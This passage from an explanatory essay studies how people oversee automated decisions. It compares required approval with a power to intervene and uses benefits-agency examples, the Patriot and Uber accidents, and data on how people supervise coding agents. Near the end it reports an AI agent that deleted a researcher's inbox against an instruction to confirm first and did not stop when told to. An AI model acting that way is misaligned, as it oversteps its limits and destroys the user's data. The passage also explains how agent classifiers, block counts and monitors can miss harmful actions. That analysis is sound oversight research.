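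The two sides are partly arguing about different terms in the estimate. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, was defending its error rate when he told ProPublica that it let the company cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny. The plaintiffs' complaint about rubber-stamping concerns the catch rate. The doctors' haste would not harm patients if the software were never wrong.

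At least one of Cigna's denials was wrong. Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because no earlier record showed the deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. One reversal isn't enough to estimate an error rate, and appeals in general are a poor guide because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. We therefore don't know how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong.

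### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

An organization can estimate its reviewers' catch rate by putting known errors in front of them and counting how many they stop, as Anthropic did with the testers. Waiting for natural errors is much slower, because a second officer who rechecked 1,000 of the agency's proposals would find only about ten wrong ones, too few to estimate the first officer's catch rate well.

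At the agency, a test could go as follows:

1. **Define a catch.** A planted case is one in which the claimant is entitled to the money. The agency decides beforehand whether only a refusal counts as a catch, or also a request for more documents.
2. **Copy real mistakes.** Past suspensions that the agency reversed on appeal are a good source, in roughly the proportions in which they occurred. An officer will easily spot a claimant aged 140, but that says little about ordinary errors. Even realistic cases probably make the catch rate look too high, because they come from mistakes that somebody noticed.
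3. **Make the signature harmless.** The planted cases use invented claimants, and the payment system blocks any action on them. Someone signs one as a trial before the test begins.
4. **Hide the cases in ordinary work.** They appear at random times and look like every other proposal. The agency tells officers that it runs such tests, but not when or on which cases.
5. **Count wrongful refusals too.** A second officer rechecks a sample of refused proposals. Otherwise an officer who refused everything would score 100%.
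6. **Repeat the test after any change.** A new screen, a larger workload or a retrained model can all alter the result.

Planting too many errors at once would spoil the test, because the officer is likely to notice and start looking harder. Planting 100 cases in one week would add 20 a day to the usual five wrong proposals. Spreading them over three months would add fewer than two a day to a list of 500.

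Planting more errors makes the estimate more precise. If the officer catches a share c of n planted errors, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(c(1 − c)/n), which is widest when the officer catches half. The formula wrongly gives a margin of zero when the officer catches every error, so the last column of the table gives the highest miss rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect score.

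| Planted errors | Margin if the officer catches half | Possible miss rate if the officer catches all |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±22 percentage points | Up to 14% |
| 50 | ±14 points | Up to 6% |
| 100 | ±10 points | Up to 3% |
| 400 | ±5 points | Up to 0.7% |

About 100 planted errors is a sensible minimum for most purposes. With 20, the agency could identify an officer who catches almost nothing, but couldn't distinguish a catch rate of 35% from one of 65%. To have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall between early and late in the day as large as the one in Anthropic's experiment, from 17% to 5%, it would need about 100 in each period. If several officers share the work, 100 planted errors are enough to estimate the group's catch rate, but estimating each officer's rate takes about 100 per officer.

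If the officer catches 30 of 100, the catch rate is 30%, plus or minus nine percentage points. If 100 real proposals a month are wrong, between 61 and 79 of them would then get through.

In practice the agency doesn't know that 100 proposals are wrong, and it can't learn this from planted errors. It has to estimate the error rate separately, by having someone recheck a random sample of real proposals. If that person finds ten wrong ones in 1,000, the true error rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%. The most favorable ends of both ranges give about 30 wrong suspensions a month, and the least favorable ends give about 140. Most of that spread comes from the error rate, so the agency would narrow it faster by rechecking more proposals than by planting more errors.

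## Estimating what a power to intervene catches

When the benefits officer may object to suspensions but doesn't have to approve them, a wrong suspension goes ahead unless the officer opens the case, notices the error and objects before the end of the day. The catch rate is therefore a product of three shares:

catch rate = share looked at × share noticed × share stopped in time

The share looked at is the fraction of all wrong proposals that the officer opens. The share noticed is the fraction of those opened proposals that the officer notices are wrong, and the share stopped in time is the fraction of those noticed that the officer stops in time.

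Suppose the officer opens 100 of the day's 500 proposals, picked at random. Six working hours allow 3.6 minutes for each, less than the five minutes a proper check takes, so assume the officer notices 80% of the errors in those files. Assume too that 5% of objections arrive after the system has sent the day's suspensions.

Now suppose the agency sorts the list so that the proposals most likely to be wrong come first, and the top fifth contains 60% of the errors. The officer still opens 100 files a day.

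| | Random fifth | Ranked fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong proposals looked at | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Share of those noticed | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Share of those stopped in time | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Catch rate | 15.2% | 45.6% |
| Wrong suspensions stopped, out of 100 a month | About 15 | About 46 |

With the random fifth, even an officer who caught every error and always objected in time would save only 20 people a month. A better choice of files can raise that limit, but training the officer can't. Absence also lowers the share of files looked at. If the officer is ill one day in 20 and nobody fills in, the catch rates fall to about 14% and 43%.

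The ranking is worse than random selection for the 40 people a month whose wrong proposals land in the bottom four fifths. Under random selection, each had a one-in-five chance that the officer would open their file, and now they have none. If the agency ranks cases by the model's own confidence, these will be the errors the model makes with the most confidence, and the officer may miss the same kind of claimant every month. The agency can guard against this by giving the officer a few random files from the bottom four fifths each day. This also tests the ranking, because about one in 200 of those proposals should be wrong if the top fifth holds 60% of the errors.

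Checking a random fifth of the files does about as well as having an officer check 72 proposals a day and sign the rest unread, because an unread signature helps a claimant no more than an unopened file does. Ranking the proposals would help the signing officer just as much.

### Acting during, after or before a decision

The estimate assumes that the officer acts while the case is still open. Baum and Laux distinguish three times when a person on the loop can intervene. Synchronous intervention happens before the output takes effect, as when the officer objects at three in the afternoon. Asynchronous intervention happens afterward, as when an auditor reads last month's suspensions, finds that the model misread one employer's wage reports, and has it corrected. Anticipatory intervention sets limits in advance on what the system may do, such as a manager's rule that it may never suspend someone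 who is in the hospital.

Only the officer can correct a case that has gone wrong in a way nobody expected. The auditor gets to the case after the claimant has gone without a payment, and can arrange back pay but can't undo a missed rent payment. The manager acts before the case exists. A limit can change what happens to an individual, as the hospital rule will for a patient on today's list, but that rule doesn't help someone whose record the model has confused with a neighbor's.

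In the estimate, the auditor and the manager change the number of wrong proposals, while the officer changes the share that get through. If new limits removed 30 of the month's 100 wrong proposals and the ranked review worked equally well on the other 70, about 38 wrong suspensions would get through instead of 54. The agency would also have to count the correct suspensions that the limits block.

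It is harder to settle whether setting limits is still a human role in the decision. Almost every design choice restricts what a system can do later, so without further conditions every programmer would count as permanently on the loop. Baum and Laux set three conditions: the limits must apply to a system already in operation, they must concern the particular place where it is used, and the person must be able to inspect the results and revise the limits. They consider being able to revise the limits the most important condition, and they classify a choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life as design.

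By these conditions, the manager is on the loop if they can see how the hospital rule works and change it. A contractor who permanently built the same rule into the software before selling it is only a designer. A manager who could change the rule but hasn't looked at it for three years still formally meets the conditions, so an auditor should ask when somebody last reviewed the rule and what evidence they used.

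The manager's role, though, is in the process and not in any one claimant's suspension. If the agency kept the manager's limits and abolished the officer's job, it could truthfully say that humans controlled the system, but it couldn't tell a claimant that someone could have stopped the suspension. This distinction doesn't depend on the tool the manager uses, so a manager who tightens the rule at three o'clock to keep a payment on tonight's list running has intervened during the decision.

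Baum and Laux expect limits set in advance to remain workable for AI agents that act too fast and at too large a scale for people to monitor. That seems right for dangers that people can describe beforehand. For example, a driver can already adjust the sensitivity of automatic emergency braking in advance, even though the braking itself happens too fast for anyone to correct in the moment.

### Why watching is difficult

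A power to intervene depends on someone paying attention while nothing is going wrong. A watcher's ability to detect rare events can fall as the watch goes on, which is called vigilance decline. In a related problem, automation complacency, people monitor a system too little because it usually works.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed the research on complacency after the fatal Uber crash of 2018. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), cites evidence from air traffic control, aviation crashes, simulated industrial plants and the grounding of a passenger ship. People tend to get worse at detecting a system's failures as the system becomes more reliable.

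Suppose the agency's model improves until only ten of its 10,000 monthly proposals are wrong. An officer checking a random fifth would come across an error about twice a month, instead of once a day. If boredom halved the share of these errors they noticed, from 80% to 40%, their catch rate would fall from about 15% to under 8%. But only nine wrong suspensions a month would get through, compared with 85 before. The better model would still be worth adopting, even though complacency is a reason not to count on the officer to catch its errors.

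In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), as Baum and Laux summarize it, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation changes human work instead of eliminating it, and that the remaining work is often more demanding just when the person has less practice and involvement. An officer who used to calculate entitlements by hand would know the rule on seasonal wages. After two years of watching the model do it, they may have forgotten that rule, even though seasonal workers' cases are the ones the model gets wrong.

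Long use of a system can also change how the person overseeing it thinks. Baum and Laux give the example of a clinician overseeing an early-warning system in an intensive care unit. Over time, the clinician learns to see danger in the same patterns the software flags, and this still shapes their judgment when they override it. Their review is therefore less independent of the software than it appears.

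*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) reports a direct test of a power to intervene. Each participant supervised four simulated drones that had to destroy a set of targets within a time limit, with one of four levels of automated help. At the highest level, "management by exception", the automation went ahead unless the operator objected. This level had the best results on several measures, including average score, but the drones also destroyed friendly targets by mistake more often.

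The studies of complacency that the NTSB cites date from 1982 to 2010. In Anthropic's 2026 experiment with permission prompts, testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in long sessions. Each command needed their approval, so the experiment shows that attention to AI agents can be poor but doesn't measure how well people watch an agent that runs without asking.

### Two aircraft shot down in 2003

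During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The official findings don't fit well with how writers on automation often present the two cases, as examples of a weapon acting by itself while humans failed to stop it. The cases also differ from each other.

A Patriot battery in Kuwait hit a British Tornado returning from Iraq on the night of March 22. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) finds that the system had classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radar, and that the crew then launched the interceptor. They had about one minute to decide. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command reached the same conclusion and found that the crew had followed existing procedures in firing.

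An operator fired the missile, but that alone doesn't show that the system needed an operator to fire, since a person can also act before a timer runs out. The Ministry of Defence provided better evidence when it judged that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had delayed firing, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. That assumes the missile would not have launched while they waited. The crew's approval was therefore most likely required, and the two airmen died because the crew wrongly gave it.

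The crew looked at the case but didn't notice the error. The Army had trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The criteria for recognizing a hostile missile were very broad, the Tornado's identification signal had failed without the two airmen knowing, and the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. With another minute, the crew might have learned more about the aircraft, but they had little equipment for doing so.

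On April 2, a Patriot killed Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command found that operators at two batteries and a command center had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. The operators grew more confident as they heard each other's reports, and the command center then ordered two missiles launched.

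A human therefore ordered the shot, but it's less clear whether anyone at the launchers then had to approve it. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but gives no further detail from the investigators. According to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other*, commanders responded to the loss by barring crews from putting launchers in fully automatic modes. The ban shows that such modes existed, but the launchers may not have been in one that day. If they were, the operators had only the power to stop a launch that their commanders had just ordered.

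The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic" and suited to heavy missile attacks. But in this war, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, while the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. The batteries wrongly downed two aircraft, about one per 20,000 missions, so few operators would have seen such a mistake before they had to recognize one.

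The armed forces made several changes after the two shootdowns. The Defense Science Board called for more operator control over major actions, and the engineering psychologist John Hawley led the US Army's efforts to improve the vigilance of Patriot operators. In Britain, the Royal Air Force commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended checking every aircraft's identification signal after takeoff and having a cockpit warning for every way the equipment could fail. Misidentification has continued elsewhere. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* notes that a US Navy ship shot down a US fighter over the Red Sea in December 2024 after mistaking it for a Houthi missile. Both crew members ejected safely.

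### The Uber test car in 2018

The Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, is a clearer example of a power to intervene, because Uber relied on the operator to prevent collisions that the software could not.

The car first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, while it was still on a curve. According to the NTSB, even an attentive driver might not have seen her from there. The car reached the straight section 3.9 seconds before impact, about 243 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

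The operator was streaming a television show on a phone near the bottom of the center console. They looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. The operator told investigators that they had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no sign of this. The operator looked down toward the phone for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. If hazards had been equally likely at every moment, the operator would have been watching the road for at most about two thirds of them.

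The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking might have helped, but they turned off whenever Uber's system was driving, because Volvo and Uber thought the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes might receive conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed perfect sensors, but a test-track experiment by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, also found that a standard car of the same model would either miss the pedestrian or hit her much more slowly.

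Uber's own system could also brake, but its designers had limited its braking to avoid sudden stops for false alarms. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, the system sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because it was not designed to brake hard for a crash it could no longer prevent.

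The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor oversight of its operators as a contributing one. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The NTSB described the long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which may be right, but streaming a show is also a deliberate choice. The crash is therefore weaker evidence about people who try to stay alert and can't.

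Uber changed this setup when it resumed testing in December 2018. It put two operators in each car, left Volvo's warning and braking systems on, and let its own system brake hard to lessen the impact of an unavoidable crash. It also gradually removed the one-second delay. A new camera alerted the operator and notified a supervisor when the operator looked away from the road for several seconds, and Uber limited operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift.

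### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is a more recent study of how people choose to supervise an AI system. It examines the use of Claude Code, which at that time asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full auto-approval in roughly 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common. New users, with around ten sessions, interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.)

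Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which users stop approving each action and start watching for trouble. In the terms used here, they change from gates to switches. The interruptions show that some users who no longer approve each action are still paying attention. But we don't know whether users were watching during the turns they didn't interrupt.

The rise could also have happened without experienced users watching more carefully. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one, so has little need to interrupt. Suppose, for simplicity, that people interrupt only in auto-approved sessions, and always in a quarter of the turns in those sessions. Doubling the share of such sessions from 20% to 40% would then raise interruptions from 5% to 10% of all turns, slightly more than the rise Anthropic found, even if nobody became more attentive. Anthropic also notes that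 experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

The study can't show how many errors people catch, because it didn't count the errors. Two users could each interrupt nine turns in 100 but have very different catch rates. If the first user's agent makes ten mistakes and the user stops nine of them, the catch rate is 90%. If the second user's agent makes 50 mistakes and the user stops three of them, then interrupts six other turns because the agent is slow, the catch rate is 6%.

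Many interruptions have nothing to do with errors. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 of them. In 32%, the user corrected Claude or supplied technical context it lacked, so not all of these were responses to mistakes. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 14% the user had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

Within Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The company interprets this fall as a good sign and the rise in interruptions among experienced users as a sign of active monitoring. Both interpretations may be correct, but they show that the number of interventions alone does not measure oversight.

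The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Someone who checks only at the end of a 45-minute turn can undo some of the agent's work, but is too late to prevent anything that took effect during the turn.

Claude Code also stops to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it does so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupt it. When it waits for an answer, the user becomes a gate for that step and doesn't have to be watching. These questions can't replace monitoring, because an agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to ask.

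### Drills and timed stops

An organization can measure the catch rate of a power to intervene with unannounced drills, a version of the planted-error test with a deadline. It should also time the stop control separately, because an alert officer with a slow control and a distracted officer with a fast one need different remedies. An intervention works only if

time to notice + time to decide + time for the stop to work < time until the output takes effect.

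At the agency, the whole procedure could go as follows:

1. Put invented claimants on the live list, with the same block on real payments as in the planted-error test.
2. Time the control first. Tell the officer to stop a named test case at once, and record how long it takes until the system confirms that the payment will continue. Repeat this about 20 times, including in the last few minutes before the deadline.
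3. Plan around the slow stops, not the average. If 19 stops take under four minutes but one takes 25 because the officer's login has expired, an objection made 20 minutes before the deadline isn't safe.
4. Begin the unannounced drills. Add wrong proposals at random times, including late in the shift, after quiet weeks and on days when a substitute is on duty. Let the ranking software place them, because a tester who put them at the top would make the share looked at appear too high.
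5. For each drill, record whether the officer opened the case, whether they objected or reported a problem, and whether the payment was still running after the deadline.
6. Practice stopping the entire day's list as well. Check who has the authority to do it, how long it takes, and what happens to suspensions that the system has already started to process.

After 100 drills, the results might look like this:

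| Step | Drills that got this far | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposal on the list | 100 | |
| Officer opened it | 62 | 62% |
| Officer noticed the error | 50 | 81% |
| Payment continued after the deadline | 47 | 94% |

The catch rate is 47%, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The officer never opened 38 of the cases, missed the error in 12 and was too late for three. This agency should therefore improve its ranking or hire another officer before it spends money on a faster objection button.

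Such drills for a car or a weapon need a simulator or a closed track, since nobody should create a real hazard to test an operator. After the Tempe crash, outside reviewers advised Uber to check on its operators periodically and without warning. Uber's new camera could show whether operators were looking at the road, but not whether they would recognize a hazard or brake in time.

As with planted errors, frequent drills may make the officer check more carefully, which is useful if the drills continue. If the agency stops them after a good result, the officer goes back to a list on which almost everything is correct, and the measured catch rate will probably be too high.

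## Choosing between the two, or combining them

Suppose the benefits officer is away for two days and nobody fills in. The model proposes 1,000 suspensions in that time, 10 of them wrong. If each suspension needs the officer's signature, all 1,000 wait. No claimant wrongly loses money, but the agency keeps paying 990 people it should have stopped paying. If suspensions take effect unless the officer objects, all 1,000 go through, including the 10 wrong ones.

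The choice turns on which silence costs more. Let W be the cost of one wrong suspension, and D the cost of delaying one correct suspension until the officer returns. The two days cost 990 × D under the signature rule and 10 × W under the objection rule, so the signature rule is cheaper if W is more than 99 times D. For any error rate p, a required approval fails more cheaply when

p × W > (1 − p) × D.

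If the average payment is $30 a day and the agency can't recover overpayments, each delay costs $60. A wrong suspension would then have to do more than $5,940 of harm to justify the signature rule. The harm could easily exceed that if the claimant misses the rent and loses their home, but not if the agency restores the money the next morning. A better model also weakens the case for requiring approval. If only one proposal in 1,000 were wrong, W would have to be 999 times D.

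The signature rule may prevent wrong suspensions only until the officer comes back to 1,500 proposals, 15 of them wrong. If a manager wants the list cleared by evening, the officer can check 72 properly and must sign the rest unread, so about 14 wrong suspensions go out. The wait protects claimants only if the agency uses it to find a substitute or gives the officer more time to check the proposals.

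### A rule for ordinary days

On most days the officer is at work, so the catch rates matter too. A required approval is better when

wrong outputs × (gate's catch rate − switch's catch rate) × W > total cost of delaying correct outputs.

The left side is the harm from errors that a required approval would stop but a power to intervene would miss. The estimate of how many errors intervention catches should include days when nobody is watching. When approval is required, a reviewer's absence instead adds to the delays on the right side.

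If the switch has the higher catch rate, the left side is negative, and the gate can't be justified however much harm each error does. This can easily happen. A signing officer who has time to check only 72 proposals a day catches about 13% of the errors, while an objecting officer with a ranked list catches about 43%, even with one sick day in 20. The objecting officer stops about 30 more wrong suspensions a month. Baum and Laux make the more general point that effective monitoring on the loop may provide better oversight than perfunctory approval in the loop.

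The choice between requiring approval and allowing intervention depends heavily on whether people can undo the action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends always requiring approval for an AI agent's irreversible actions, such as sending emails, and generally not for reversible ones, such as reading files. It also recommends considering how far an action's effects reach, what it costs, how new it is, and how confident the agent is that it has understood the user.

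Sorting actions by whether they can be undone is a sensible starting point, but reading counts as reversible only when the contents aren't sensitive, because nobody can unread a private message. Waiting can also do irreversible harm. A car that needed approval before every emergency stop would hit people while it waited.

Designers can also lower W directly. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, dry runs and reversible deletions. The agency could similarly let any clerk restore a suspended payment within an hour of a claimant's call. That might protect more people than a second officer would.

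There can be too many proposals for people to check each one carefully before approving it. At five minutes each, checking 500 proposals a day takes about 42 hours, which is work for seven officers with six free hours each. When there are too many cases to approve individually and too little time to intervene, people can control the system only by setting its limits in advance and revising them.

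### Ranking the cases under both rules

One objection to comparing 13% with 43% is that only the second officer had a ranked list. With the same list, the signing officer could also start with the riskiest cases and sign the rest unread.

If the signing officer signs 400 files without reading them, at five seconds each, that takes 33 minutes and leaves time to read about 91 of the 100 riskiest files. The officer would then catch about 44% of the errors, almost the same share as the objecting officer. Ranking the files by risk therefore favors neither rule in errors caught. The objection rule still avoids delays, and it doesn't leave 400 files a day marked as approved when nobody has considered them.

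A better use of the ranking is to apply the choice rule to each part of the list separately. If the top fifth holds 60% of the errors, the two-day absence looks like this:

| | Riskiest fifth | Other four fifths |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals in two days | 200 | 800 |
| Wrong proposals | 6 | 4 |
| Error rate | 3% | 0.5% |
| Approval fails more cheaply if one wrong suspension costs more than | 32 delays | 199 delays |

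If a wrong suspension does as much harm as 100 delays, the officer should have to sign the riskiest fifth of suspensions and be free to object to the rest. During the officer's absence, 194 correct suspensions would wait, compared with 990 if all suspensions needed a signature, and four wrong ones would go out, compared with 10 if none did.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends combining the roles, but assigns them according to stakes. People would approve decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable groups, monitor the others, and review the system's overall performance. The agency should consider both risk and stakes, since the expected harm from not intervening depends on p × W. A proposal that is probably correct may still need a person's approval if the claimant has no savings.

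### Experiments on consent and exception

Researchers who study how people supervise drones have compared the two arrangements for decades. They call a required approval "management by consent" and a power to intervene "management by exception".

The results are mixed. In a 2002 experiment by Ruff and colleagues, operators controlled simulated remote vehicles in a search for targets. They performed clearly better with consent than with either exception or manual control, according to Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, report that a later study by Ruff's group found no difference. They also object that the two studies assigned one level of automation to flying, navigation and weapons together, which makes it hard to tell where consent helped.

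Liu, Reynolds and colleagues (2013), in *Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences and Automation Management Strategies*, tested both arrangements in a drone simulator with pilots, air traffic controllers and people who were neither. They found no significant difference between the arrangements in performance, workload or awareness of the situation. A small study can miss a real difference, so this doesn't prove that the two are equal.

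In the 2005 drone experiment by Mitchell and colleagues, operators in the veto mode scored well but seemed to destroy more friendly targets. This evidence is weaker than it looks because only three of the 12 participants used each level of automation, in two half-hour sessions. In the veto mode, operators had up to 30 seconds to cancel before a drone armed or fired. At the other three levels, they had to give the command to fire, with varying help from the computer.

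All three of those levels were gates, but none was management by consent. The researchers left out level 5, the approval level, partly because they considered it similar to the veto mode at level 6, although an action the human doesn't respond to is blocked at level 5 and goes ahead at level 6.

The veto mode also cut the time the drones spent waiting for attention. In the busier session, it clearly outscored the level where the computer recommended schedule changes, but it did not do significantly better than the two simpler levels. The recommendations had tempted operators to rearrange the whole schedule while urgent tasks waited.

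The evidence for the apparent excess of wrongly destroyed targets is weak. The entire experiment produced only eight such errors, seven of them in the busier session, and the difference between levels was far from statistically significant (p = 0.878). The fully manual level, where nothing fired without the operator, had the most errors. The researchers attribute the errors in the veto mode to complacency, and they may be right, but eight errors are too few to show it.

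The operators also rarely used the veto button. They correctly canceled an action 13 times in that mode, but used the button for only five of those. In the other eight cases they removed the target from the drone's plan, so a count of button presses would have missed most of their interventions.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of supervising an AI assistant. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, followed a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

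One group had to approve or block every action, and blocked 59.6% of the seven excessive ones. In the second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and asked participants about the other ten, which included all seven excessive ones. That group blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions. The third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. Its blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than the first group's, with a 95% interval of 8 to 32 points.

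The third group's members set hardly any limits in advance, so their result doesn't show that such limits fail. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. In all, people approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. Writing a rule may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, although the experiment didn't test that explanation. Yan also added participants to this group alone after the initial random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

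In the first two groups, people who saw only ten prompts approved 46% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% for those who saw all 18. This is some evidence that removing routine approvals doesn't make people more careful with the important ones, at least over a session of about two minutes of decisions. The drop in refusals in Anthropic's experiment came in much longer sessions.

None of Yan's groups had a veto window, because every action that reached a person waited for an answer. The experiment therefore compares ways of deciding when to require approval, and doesn't compare required approval with a power to intervene. Together with the drone studies, it gives an agency little reason to expect either arrangement to work better in general, and good reason to measure the catch rate of each on its own cases.

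### Auto mode in Claude Code

People who use AI agents already combine the two roles. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who set limits before an agent started, planned with it, watched it work and reviewed the results. Claude Code's auto mode has several of these practices built in.

Before the agent runs a command, the software applies the user's permission rules. It ignores any "allow" rule so broad that almost every command would qualify, because those commands would otherwise skip the next check. The AI classifier then blocks the action if it seems destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier is meant never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address.

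After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. According to Anthropic, Claude Code returns to manual approvals if the agent can't make progress, which means three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The user can also interrupt at any time. The no-response test gives a different answer at different points:

| Point in the session | If the user does nothing | The user's role |
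|---|---|---|
| Rules set in advance | The existing rules stay in force | On the loop, if the user can see the effects and revise the rules |
| The classifier allows an action | The action runs | Switch, if the user is watching and has time to interrupt |
| The classifier blocks an action and the agent tries another route | The session continues without that action | No role in the block, but still a switch for what follows |
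| The agent asks for permission | The action waits | Gate |
| Three blocks in a row or twenty in a session | Each action needing approval waits | Gate |

The human role is weakest in the second row. A person can stop a session, but a deletion that takes half a second is over before they have read the command. The classifier is therefore the main protection, and the human's rules are the backup.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a company article about three customers, describes an engineer at the robotics company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. The agent ran until 5 a.m. and produced three proposed code changes. The engineer could stop it throughout the night, but that power gave no protection if they were asleep. The morning review was a required approval if nobody could add the changes to the shared code without it.

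The same engineer bans the most dangerous commands and goes back to approving comments on colleagues' code before they go out. An engineer at the software company Gusto weighs how catastrophic a mistake would be, and checks each step by hand when the agent touches live infrastructure. Both engineers apply something close to the choice rule to each action.

Returning to manual approval after three blocks is safe if nobody is there, because the agent waits. If a user is there, though, a weaker reviewer takes over from a stronger one, since the classifier far outperformed the human testers in Anthropic's experiment. A user who knows that something has just gone wrong three times will probably read more carefully than those testers did, but Anthropic hasn't published a catch rate for that situation. The company could avoid the problem by keeping the classifier's veto during manual approval.

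The count of blocks also can't reveal harmful actions that the classifier misses. If the classifier wrongly labels a series of them safe, the count stays at zero and nobody gets a prompt. Random checks of allowed actions would help, as they do at the bottom of the agency's ranked list.

OpenAI's agent Operator combines the roles in another way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes its three tiers: the user confirms actions with real-world consequences, the agent refuses some high-risk tasks, and on sensitive sites such as email it works only under active supervision. If the agent stops whenever the user looks away, the last tier requires the user's presence but leaves them to decide whether to intervene. This prevents the agent from working unattended on those sites, but the user may still watch the screen without paying attention.

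Software has to enforce both a required approval and a power to intervene, because an agent may not follow instructions. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when told to.

### One person in two roles

Under the combined arrangement, the benefits officer approves the riskiest fifth of the list and monitors the rest. Baum and Laux don't consider this contradictory, but they warn of a tension between the two roles. Someone whose approval keeps the process running is part of that process. They become familiar with the cases but can lose the critical distance they need to judge the process.

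For example, the officer might notice in March that the model has been misreading seasonal wages since January. Reporting this means admitting that they signed dozens of the resulting suspensions. The officer's manager may also judge them by how quickly they clear the list, in which case stopping it for a day to do the right thing would count against them.

AI agents add a third role for users, besides approving actions and intervening in them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that a user's responses can also be used to train the model. A careless click may therefore authorize an action, fail to prevent harm, and train the next version of the model to treat the action as acceptable.

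Baum and Laux propose two remedies. The first is to divide oversight into layers and assign them to different people. At the agency, the officer would watch individual cases, an analyst would look for patterns across months, and a compliance officer would check that the agency follows the law. The analyst could find the seasonal-wage error without having signed any decisions. This works only if the analyst has independent evidence, such as rechecked files and successful appeals, and not just the officer's approval rate.

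The second remedy, for cases where nobody else is available, is that the system should show the person when their judgment conflicts with an independent benchmark. Suppose the officer is about to sign a suspension because the model found a new employer, but the tax office's register lists no such job. The screen could show the conflict and prompt the officer to resolve it before signing. A second model trained on the officer's past decisions would be a poor benchmark, since it would tend to repeat the officer's mistakes. The warnings must also be rare enough that the officer doesn't start dismissing them by reflex.

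Baum and Laux accept that neither remedy removes the tension. Separate layers seem safer than a warning where an agency has the resources for them, because a warning still leaves the decision with the person whose independence is in doubt.

### Judging beside the system or through it

Two people with the same power over a decision can differ in how independently they judge it. Baum and Laux distinguish people who judge beside a system from those who judge through it, based on whether the person could, in principle, have reached the same judgment by independent means.

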